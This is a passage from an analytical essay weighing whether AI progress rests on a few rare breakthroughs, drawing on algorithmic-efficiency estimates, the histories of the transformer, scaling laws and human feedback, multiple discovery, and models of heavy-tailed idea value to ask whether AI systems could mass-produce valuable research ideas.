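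The larger reason to doubt the 88% is that nobody has trained an LSTM with anything close to the compute used in 2023. Anson Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, notes that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the first version extended the curves to 10^23. Over such a distance, a small mistake in a slope greatly changes the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two big changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so its concentration in those changes is more certain than its size.

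LSTMs may also scale better than the experiments showed, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Without the transformer, they would presumably have worked on LSTMs or found another design. The 352x figure is the transformer's gain over an old method, and its gain over whatever the field would otherwise have used by 2023 could be much smaller.

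Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2x, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10^22 operations and the other 20x at 10^20. If the gain is 7x, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction would get 77% of the credit, and counting mixture-of-experts as a third big idea would raise the share to 97%. Whether the gains look more or less concentrated therefore depends on what counts as a big idea.

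Ho is no more confident in his own earlier estimate, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. He accepts that correcting this assumption might lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, which would leave less of the gain to explain.

### Better data

Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, because a model that needs less data might have a better algorithm or better training text. Ho now thinks better data explains a large part of the progress. His best guess is that efficiency across all of training improves 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs look too similar to explain a gain that large.

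Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text or text written by other models, and they aimed this data at the tasks they cared about. Millidge allows that new algorithms, including Muon and reinforcement learning, have recently begun to contribute more. He thinks even reinforcement learning's success owes a lot to data, because a model has to be good enough to earn some reward before it can learn from rewards.

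The most direct test is an experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). The experiment took one published method for building and training a model and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. It then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data were worth 12.0x and six years of better methods 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounted for about 66% of the combined gain.

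All the models in this experiment were transformers, so it provides no evidence about the 352x. It suggests that, once the transformer existed, much of the improvement came from collecting and filtering text. This weakens the sceptical view that AI needs rare insights to make progress. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the article cites, noted that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by training models on different data and seeing which did best. But the models in the experiment were small, and filtering may matter less for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. Gundlach thinks that developers gained more from improving how they used data than from improving its quality. GPT-2's developers probably repeated a small dataset many times, and he estimates that higher quality, with the amount of text held constant, gave a gain of 2x to 4x.

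Steven Byrnes gives a broader breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he warns that he has never trained a language model. Under improvements to the core learning algorithm, he counts the transformer and a further gain of about 10x since 2018. He counts better data separately, along with methods for handling long texts, though he can't quantify the value of those methods. Another category is optimization for particular chips and training runs. This work never ends, but its gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

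Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware might explain 6x, the learning algorithm 5x, optimization 2.5x and better data 8x, numbers he chose to fit the total. Excluding hardware leaves 100x, with 45% of the credit going to data, 35% to the learning algorithm and 20% to optimization. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that he underestimates the algorithms, and puts the Muon optimizer alone at about 2x.

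His remarks on optimization also expose a weakness in the accounts that favour big ideas. When a company buys more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers work hard to get back to the old level of efficiency. A measurement of efficiency then shows no progress, although the larger run would have failed or cost far more without the engineers. The Dwarkesh Podcast article similarly argues that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made training stable and affordable at a larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM could only grow to a factor of hundreds because this work made the large training runs possible, so the people who did it deserve part of the credit.

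### Gains after pretraining

All these estimates concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, or small models that have had little other training. They omit most of what developers now do afterwards. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. On three science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain from early reasoning models was around 10x. This matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer but is far below the 352x. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that performance jumped suddenly with reasoning models, which then improved two to three times faster than other models. Several other things changed in the same months,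 including how much compute models used to answer each question, so the whole acceleration can't safely be attributed to one idea.

These gains probably depend on scale too. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that a model already has some chance of producing, and Ho thinks that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the transformer changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for reasoning training. The estimates also leave out reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the three usual examples of a breakthrough, because they measure how well a model predicts text, and a model can become much more useful without getting better at that.

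## Whether a breakthrough is a single idea

The estimate that two ideas account for 88% of the gain in efficiency treats the transformer as one idea. The papers that led to it contain several ideas that different people had over about four years. Scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback also developed in steps. How unequal ideas seem in value depends on whether each step is counted separately or the whole series is counted as one idea.

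### The transformer

In 2014, neural networks for translation were new. One network, the encoder, compressed a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list. Translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was the bottleneck. Their encoder kept a separate list for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder scored all the source words for relevance and took a weighted average of their lists. If e_j is the score of source word j, its weight is exp(e_j) divided by the sum of exp(e_k) over all source words k, so the weights add to 1.

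This mechanism, called attention, raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 in models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Bahdanau and colleagues credit Alex Graves with a similar mechanism for generating handwriting in 2013. Graves's mechanism could only move forwards through the text, which doesn't suit translation between languages with different word orders.

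Attention at first connected a translation to its source, whereas self-attention connects the words of a single passage to one another. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016), by Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata, added self-attention to an LSTM, which still processed the passage one word at a time. Five months later, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), by Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, dropped the word-by-word processing in a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model matched the 86.3% accuracy of Cheng's network with about a ninth of the parameters and could handle all the words in parallel. Adding self-attention raised its accuracy to 86.8%.

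Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on that model, then proposed replacing recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with self-attention, according to the contribution note in the transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Noam Shazeer proposed a scaling factor that stops the relevance scores from growing too large, a way of marking each word's position, and "multi-head" attention, which runs several attention calculations side by side. The team took most of the other parts from earlier work, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and shortcut connections, which came from image recognition.

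Vaswani and colleagues tested some of these parts by changing one at a time. Going from eight attention calculations to one lowered the BLEU score from 25.8 to 24.9. Changing how positions were marked had almost no effect. Removing dropout, one of the borrowed parts, lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than either change to the new parts. But all these variants kept self-attention, so the tests don't measure the value of the central change.

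### Scaling laws

Researchers found power laws in machine learning well before they had transformers. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill in which errors on a language task seemed to fall as a power of the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, tested the pattern in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. The error fell in proportion to m^(−β), where m is the amount of training data and β was usually between 0.07 and 0.35.

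Hestness and colleagues at Baidu tested two recurrent designs for word-level language models, one of them the LSTM, and β was about 0.066 for both. They concluded that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues later found a steeper curve for transformers, which are not recurrent, than for LSTMs, but they varied compute rather than data. The Baidu team considered more data and larger computers a safer investment than new designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

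In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* pointed out that these power laws could not predict the error of a particular model, and offered a formula that used model size and data together. Four months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published a similar formula for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and acknowledged the resemblance. They added compute as a third variable, followed some trends across more than seven orders of magnitude, and derived a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. In their fits, doubling the number of parameters cuts the error by about 5%, while making a network deeper or wider at the same size has little effect.

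Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) traced the mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to a model as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one that has finished a shorter schedule, so they underestimated how well models could perform when trained on less data. This contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher using the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and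 over four times the data.

Researchers are still revising the result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and disputed the published confidence intervals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the corrected rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who want low running costs now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends.

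### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback predates the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Morris, in his Freethink essay, says was to his knowledge the first to propose it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on Atari games and simulated robots, and described the basic approach as already known. It lists ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and follows the approach of a 2012 paper by Riad Akrour and colleagues. That earlier paper dealt with much simpler tasks and relied on features that people had defined by hand.

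The formula that turns comparisons into scores is older still, dating from 1952. If a model gives two behaviours the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks. People compared one- or two-second video clips and saw less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

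OpenAI researchers applied the method to the style of generated text in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to create InstructGPT, which handles a broad range of requests. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the system's outputs. Human judges preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues call their work a "direct application" of the existing method.

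### Counting steps or names

In their latest figures, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 352x of a 3,360x gain to the transformer, or 72% on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the transformer consists of four equally valuable steps: attention, self-attention, the removal of recurrence, and the parts that Shazeer added. Each step is then worth 4.3x, and the largest share held by any one idea falls from 72% to 18%. If someone instead counts the transformer and the Chinchilla correction as one idea, perhaps under the name "scaling up transformers", that idea's share is 88% of the same total gain.

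Grouping makes the tail heavier here because people gather the steps around a famous success under one name and leave the others separate. If they instead put all the steps in the field into random groups of four, the groups would be more equal than the individual steps.

The four equal steps are an assumption, and there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose two steps each give a 2x gain alone but a 20x gain together. Whichever comes first gives a 2x gain, and whichever comes second multiplies that by 10, which is 77% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The second step can therefore look like a breakthrough because it was the last one needed.

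It is usually fairer to judge an AI system on a single step than on a whole breakthrough. No one person went from the translation networks of early 2014 to the transformer, so an AI system that did so would have outperformed every person in this history. A test comparable to what those people did would start from what the field knew just before one of the steps. Even then, someone has to choose that step from the many that were possible at the time, and the histories leave out most of the steps that led to no progress.

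### Multiple discovery

Different people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the knowledge needed to make it.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others stopped working on them once they heard the result. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton still thought that genius mattered, because a great scientist makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken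 a large number of less able people.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce a pattern similar to Merton's. If ideas attract discoverers at random, with an average of one per idea, 37% of ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 6% have three. Ideas with two discoverers make up 70% of the multiple discoveries in this model, compared with 68% in Merton's data. But over a third of the ideas in the model remain undiscovered, so a long list of multiple discoveries doesn't show that every discovery was inevitable.

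Whether two discoveries are the same also depends on how broadly one describes them. Graves and Bahdanau both found ways to link each output to the relevant part of the input, but only Bahdanau's method could jump backwards in the input. Among the steps in AI, the formula that combines model size and data is the clearest case of two teams making the same discovery, because they published similar versions within four months of each other.

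### The value of having an idea sooner

If someone else would soon have had the same idea, the first person to have it saved the field some time. That time can be worth far less than everything people build on the idea. For example, if an idea brings in $10 billion a year for 20 years and someone else would have had it 18 months later, the idea is worth $200 billion in total, but having it early is worth only $15 billion. Having it early is worth more if later inventions depend on the idea, because a delay would postpone them too.

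An idea's counterfactual value is the value gained because its discoverer found it sooner than others would have. It can be more or less concentrated in a few ideas than total value is. If every idea would have arrived two years later without its discoverer, the two are equally concentrated. If the most valuable ideas attract the most people, rivals would have found them sooner, so counterfactual value is spread more evenly. For example, an idea worth $100 million a year that arrives six months early contributes as much as one worth $5 million a year that arrives ten years early. But if the most valuable ideas are also the hardest to replace, counterfactual value is more concentrated than total value, and the sceptical argument is stronger.

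### Whether there were close substitutes

The sceptic can reply that some steps had no close substitute and that earlier attempts had stalled. The transformer, however, had at least two rivals that also aimed to process text in parallel, DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S. On BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, ByteNet scored 23.8 from English to German, ConvS2S 25.2 and the smaller transformer 27.3. The smaller transformer used about a third as much compute as ConvS2S. From English to French, ConvS2S beat the smaller transformer by 40.5 to 38.1, although a larger transformer reached 41.8. By this measure, translation in 2017 would have been a few points worse without the transformer.

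The gap may have been larger for long texts. The number of operations needed to connect two words grows with the distance between them in both rivals but stays constant in a transformer. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. This favours the sceptic, because modern language models depend on long passages.

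Morris describes a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. This shows that a substitute can exist, but not how quickly anyone would have found one without a transformer to match, or whether it would have been as efficient at the largest scales.

Some of the attempts seem to have stalled because they needed better tools. Bahdanau and colleagues cite a 1997 proposal for translation with neural networks, but the approach became popular only in 2013 and 2014, when several groups published versions of it. Human feedback became practical for complex tasks in 2017, two years after DeepMind published its work on deep reinforcement learning in Atari games. In cases like these, another team would probably have made the same advance soon.

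The Chinchilla correction is harder to explain in this way. It needed no new technology, yet more than two years passed before anyone published it. In the meantime, developers trained GPT-3, Gopher and other very large models on about 300 billion words and word fragments each, far too little for their size. There was even a published warning, as Kaplan and colleagues noted that their result was the opposite of that of Hestness and colleagues, who had found that data should grow faster than model size. But a large set of careful experiments on a well-specified question corrected the mistake, and that is closer to incremental work than to the kind of insight the sceptic has in mind.

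The overlap between teams makes it harder to judge how soon other people would have succeeded. Uszkoreit worked on attention without recurrence in 2016 and on the transformer in 2017, so the short gap may reflect his head start. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 paper on human feedback and the 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Shazeer also led influential work on mixture-of-experts models. One would expect such repeated success if valuable ideas required a rare ability. But all four worked at organisations with unusually large computers and strong colleagues, which would have improved anyone's chances.

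## Why high value does not imply high difficulty

People who think a few ideas account for most of the value in AI research often also claim that those ideas took rare intellectual ability to produce. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument depends on the second claim, but it doesn't follow from the first. A winning lottery ticket is worth more than all the losing tickets combined, but it was no harder to buy.

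Ideas differ in how valuable they are, how hard they are to think of, how hard they are to recognise as good, and how many resources they take to test. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, rates the first three from 0 to 1. The probability that a scientist working on a problem thinks of the idea straight away is p, the idea's actual usefulness is u, and v is how well the scientist knew its usefulness beforehand. He defines personal creativity as c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. A textbook method that the scientist thinks of first and knows will work scores 0, however useful it is. The formula does not tie u to p, so a very useful idea can be easy or hard to think of.

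Simonton's formula leaves out the cost of testing. In AI research, a test may take minutes on one chip or require a training run that only a few companies can afford.

### Valuable ideas that were easy to have

The table sorts some ideas from AI research by value and by how hard they were to think of.

| | Fairly easy to think of | Hard to think of |
|---|---|---|
| High value | The Chinchilla correction | The transformer, taken as a whole; the Muon optimizer |
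| Low value | Halving a limit on the size of a model's output scores | Paired Head Attention, so far |

Both low-value examples come from the NanoGPT speedrun. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) call the halved limit shallow but count Paired Head Attention, a new way of interleaving pairs of attention calculations, among the speedrun's deep contributions. Like the other deep ideas, Paired Head Attention produced a modest gain there, though other developers may yet find more use for it.

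The depth of an idea was a poor guide to its value throughout the contest. Muon, which required original research, cut the training time by 21%, while a bundle of well-known techniques gave a 32% speedup. One contestant gained 8% by adapting a connection pattern from a 2015 computer-vision network, and another gained the same amount by upgrading a software library.

The Chinchilla correction was simple to state, but testing it took a lot of compute. It may also have been hard to think of, because someone first had to doubt a widely used result. Its place in the table is therefore a judgment, and hindsight probably makes it look easier than it was.

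A clearer case comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening the headlines of its advertisements by adding the line of text below, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a 2020 book on controlled experiments by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu. The company gave the idea low priority, and it waited more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The idea was easy to have and easy to test, but nobody had recognised its value. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change produces a gain this large only once every few years.

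### Research as random draws

Some economists model research as a lottery. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997), researchers draw new production techniques at random, and a draw is a breakthrough only if it beats every earlier one. After K draws, the next one has a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the best so far. Breakthroughs therefore become harder to find as technology advances. Kortum used this to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

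An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), shows why the draws have to follow a Pareto law. Productivity grew at a steady rate while the number of patents stayed flat. The average patent must therefore have brought the same percentage improvement however good the existing technique was, which only a Pareto law allows.

In Kortum's model, a breakthrough takes no more skill than a failure, because each is one random draw. More valuable ideas take longer to find only because they require more draws, an average of x^a for an idea worth more than x. A fast machine might be able to make that many draws without any special ability.

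Evidence about real scientists partly fits this picture. Simonton's equal-odds rule states that a scientist's number of successful works is proportional to their total output, so the average work has the same chance of success whether its author is prolific or not. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as H = ρT + u. Here H is the scientist's number of successes, T is their total output, ρ is the average success rate and u is the scientist's deviation from ρT. They reanalysed data on 50 American neurosurgeons and found that the rule predicted citations better than a straight line with a freely chosen slope and intercept.

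People can still have different odds under this rule. Six of the neurosurgeons had clearly higher success rates than almost all the others, and one of the most prolific had one of the lowest. The sample is small and includes only eminent people. *Not Quite Equal Odds* reports another exception. In tests where people list as many ideas as they can, the link between quantity and quality depends on a personality trait, openness to experience.

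Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, give a rival account in which the individual scientist matters. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other. The timing of that paper looks like luck, but a model in which all physicists drew their papers' impact from the same distribution did not fit the data, because the most successful papers came from people whose other papers also did well.

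In one model, a paper's citations equal Q × p, where p is luck and Q is a factor that stays fairly constant throughout a person's career. On a logarithmic scale, the variance is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between single papers. Q matters more over a career because it multiplies the citations of every paper. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best one to reach 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 and the same output can expect about 250 for their best paper. Doubling their output would add 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's, a gain of a fifth to a quarter for both. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the same model fits careers in film, music and books.

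Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that Q could reflect education, institution or field rather than talent, and that their mathematics would be the same if it did. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites this as one reason not to treat Q as a measure of ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which scientists pick papers at random and copy some of their references could also explain the finding. Whatever the cause, some sources of ideas do persistently better than others, and an AI system might be one of the worse ones.

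### The best of K ideas

How far quantity can make up for quality depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. The best of K ideas is usually close to the value that one idea in K exceeds. Under a Pareto law, this is the x for which x^(−a) = 1/K, so the best idea is worth about K^(1/a). Under an exponential law, e^(−x) = 1/K, so the best idea is worth about ln K. If a laboratory goes from 1,000 ideas to 100,000, the value of its best idea rises from about 100 to about 2,154 under a Pareto law with a = 1.5, a factor of 21.5. Under the exponential law, it rises from about 6.9 to about 11.5, a factor of 1.7.

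The table compares more distributions. In the last column, one source's ideas are each worth a tenth as much as those of a rival with 1,000 ideas. The column gives the number of ideas the first source needs per rival idea for its best to match the rival's best.

| Distribution | Gain in the best idea from 1,000 to 100,000 ideas | Ideas needed for each of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 66x | 13 |
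| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 21.5x | 32 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 4.6x | 1,000 |
| Lognormal, with the variance found for citations (1.3) | 3.8x | 6,200 |
| Exponential | 1.7x | 10^27 |

A heavy tail can therefore make it better to produce many ideas cheaply. If a is 1.5, a machine whose ideas are on average a tenth as good as a person's is still more likely to produce the best idea if it generates more than 32 times as many for the same money. Premise 1 would then count against the sceptic's conclusion, because quantity makes up for quality more easily when more of the value is concentrated in the best ideas.

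This depends on the tail being Pareto. Sinatra and colleagues fitted a lognormal instead, and on their figures the physicist with a Q of 1.2 would need about 330,000 papers to match the best of 100 papers by the physicist with a Q of 10. Under a Pareto law with a = 1.5, the same physicist would need about 2,400. It is often impossible to tell these two distributions apart using data on research, even though the number of papers needed differs by a factor of more than 100.

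Companies face the same choice when they test changes to a product. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, asked whether a company with a limited number of users should run a few large, precise tests or many small, rough ones. In their model, the company should try more ideas if a is below 3, because most of the value then comes from very large gains, which show up even in rough tests. They analysed about 1,500 experiments at Bing and estimated an a of 1.15 for the rate at which users' searches succeed.

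The estimates were about 4 for two measures of long-run use, which Bing's engineers consider more important. The long-run measures were very noisy, but the difference suggests that the same ideas can have a heavy tail by one measure of value and not by another. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying their results to newer products or very different fields, and AI research is a very different field.

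### A cap on the machine's ideas

The case for mass-producing ideas by machine assumes that the machine's best ideas can be as valuable as people's. Suppose the values of both follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, but the machine never has an idea worth more than 100. Its best idea is then worth about 63 after 1,000 draws and about 99 after 100,000. The extra draws make the best idea 1.6x as valuable, compared with 21.5x without the cap, and further draws can add at most another 1%. People, whose ideas are not capped, would need only about 1,000 draws to match the machine's 100,000.

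The cap removes much less value if all the ideas are useful rather than only the best one. With a = 1.5, ideas worth more than 100 account for just 10% of the total value, so 100,000 capped ideas would still be worth about 90 times as much as 1,000 uncapped ones. With a = 1.1, they account for 63%. The cap therefore matters less when progress comes from adding up many gains, as it mostly did in the speedrun, than when it comes from finding one exceptional design.

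Cunningham and Shetty's model has a cap of a different kind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree that a person can pick all over and an AI agent only up to a certain height. If the agent can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H),

where x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. With λ = 0.6 and no human effort, 40% of the apples stay on the tree however much anyone spends on agents. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional could in somewhere between a week and a month. Running the agent again would not double the gain, because it would find most of the apples within its reach already gone.

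In this model, an apple's height is its difficulty for the agent, and every apple counts the same. If value is unrelated to height, an agent that reaches 60% of the apples also reaches 60% of the most valuable ones. A limit on the depth of an agent's ideas limits their value only if the valuable ideas are deep, which is the point in dispute. The limit also changes over time. Cunningham and Shetty expect each stronger generation of agents to reach higher, and since they wrote, AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

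A machine might also be limited if it could only blend what it had seen. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026), a theoretical paper on copyright, treats works as points in a space. One generator in the paper can reach any point between existing works but none outside them, and running it on its own output adds nothing new. If research ideas were like this, generating more of them would only fill in the same region. That wouldn't necessarily limit their value, because a blend of two ideas can be worth more than either.

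### Repetition and the cost of testing

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent. With a = 1.5, the best of 100,000 independent ideas is worth 21.5 times as much as the best of 1,000, but if only 2,000 of the 100,000 are different, it is worth only 1.6 times as much. AI models tend to repeat themselves when asked for ideas. People also repeat one another's ideas, as the record of multiple discoveries shows, so a comparison should count the distinct ideas each source produces for a given cost.

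Someone also has to find the best idea among the 100,000. Suppose each test costs c and only the best idea earns anything, bringing in Vx if its value is x. The profit from K tests is then V × K^(1/a) − cK, which is highest when K = (V/(ac))^(a/(a − 1)). With a = 1.5, the exponent a/(a − 1) is 3, so a tenfold increase in the cost of a test cuts the number of ideas worth testing by a factor of 1,000 and the value of the best one by a factor of 100. Under an exponential law, the number worth testing falls only tenfold. Heavy tails therefore make mass production of ideas very profitable when tests are cheap, but also very sensitive to the price of a test.

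Tests are quick in some AI research. Cunningham and Shetty describe a project of Karpathy's in which an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model in two days, at about five minutes a test, and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

Ideas that help only at scale take much more compute to test. For example, a new network design might have an advantage that grows with compute C in proportion to C^0.28, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, but break even only at 10^18 operations. In a test with 10^16 operations, it would need 3.6 times as much compute as the old design and look like a failure, while a minor adjustment with a constant gain of 1.2x would look much better. At 10^23 operations, the new design would give a 25-fold gain. Testing 100,000 ideas at 10^16 operations each takes 10^21 in total. Testing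 them all at 10^20, where the new design is 3.6 times as efficient as the old one, takes 10^25, the same as 50 training runs at the 2025 frontier that Gundlach and colleagues used.

Looking at the trend takes less compute. If each idea got one test at 10^16 operations and another at 10^17, the new design's disadvantage would shrink from 3.6x to 1.9x, and all the tests together would take only about 10^22 operations. Scaling laws are useful partly because they make this kind of test possible. But it works only if the person or program running the search uses the slope as well as the score, and measures the slope accurately. Similarly, Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to be a hard area for agents because finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests cost little.

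### A picked-over field

Sceptics can accept that value and difficulty are different and still argue that they are now correlated, because researchers find the easy valuable ideas first and most of those that remain are hard.

Suppose a field starts with 400 possible ideas. Half are valuable and half are not, and in each group half are easy and half are hard. Researchers then find 90 of the 100 easy, valuable ideas. Of the 110 valuable ideas left, 100 (91%) are hard, compared with 50% of the ideas that are not valuable. Value and difficulty were unrelated at the start but are strongly correlated among the remaining ideas, which are the ones an AI system will have to find. On this argument, the Chinchilla correction shows only that an easy, valuable idea was available in 2022.

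Results from product testing support the argument. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, but only about 10% to 20% did so in heavily optimised products such as Bing and Google. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes it as industry wisdom that most ideas have little effect on a well-optimised product, while many bring big wins in one that has had little optimisation. These results show that successes become rarer as a product is optimised, as Kortum's lottery also predicts, but not that the remaining successes take more ability.

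Researchers also don't know in advance which ideas are valuable, so they try the ones that look valuable and are cheap to test. An easy idea can go untried for a long time if it looks dull or is expensive to test. The headline change raised Bing's revenue more than any other idea in its history, even though the product was already heavily optimised. The Chinchilla correction went unmade for two years in a field where companies were spending millions on single training runs. Researchers may have used up a field's ideas that are easy to have, recognise and test, while many remain that are easy to have but hard to recognise or test. Cheap machine labour would be well suited to finding these, provided the tests were affordable.

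Easy, valuable ideas also keep appearing as researchers get new tools and more compute. Speedrun participants could not have switched to FlexAttention before it existed, and by Ho's account, training models to reason became worthwhile only with larger models. With more compute, each test takes up a smaller share of a laboratory's budget.

Kortum's model leaves this out because its distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes. Kortum noted in 1994 that successful research could create general knowledge that shifts the distribution, but left the idea for later work. With a = 1.5, a shift that doubled the value of every possible idea would raise the best one by as much as drawing 2.8 times as many ideas.

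The sceptic can reply that tools such as FlexAttention depend on earlier insights, and some easy ideas may indeed run out if the insights stop. But faster chips and larger budgets also create easy ideas, and neither requires a new insight into AI. In the speedrun, most new records still came from ideas that contestants had imported or adapted, even after almost two years of public competition on a single small problem. Inventions did become more common among the later records, as one would expect if contestants were running out of ideas to borrow.

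## Finding a problem and solving one

Everyone who entered the NanoGPT speedrun knew the goal beforehand, so the contest was an exercise in problem-solving, which means answering a question that someone has already asked. Problem-finding means noticing or formulating a question worth answering. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is more plausible if breakthroughs come from problem-finding, because practice at solving problems set by other people may not teach anyone to choose good ones.

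Much research lies between the two. In 2014 Bahdanau and colleagues wanted better machine translation, as their whole field did, but they chose their own sub-problem, the fixed-length list of numbers that linked the two networks. Choosing a measure of success is another intermediate case. A team that trains a model to please human judges, when everyone else trains models to predict text, has changed what counts as a good model.

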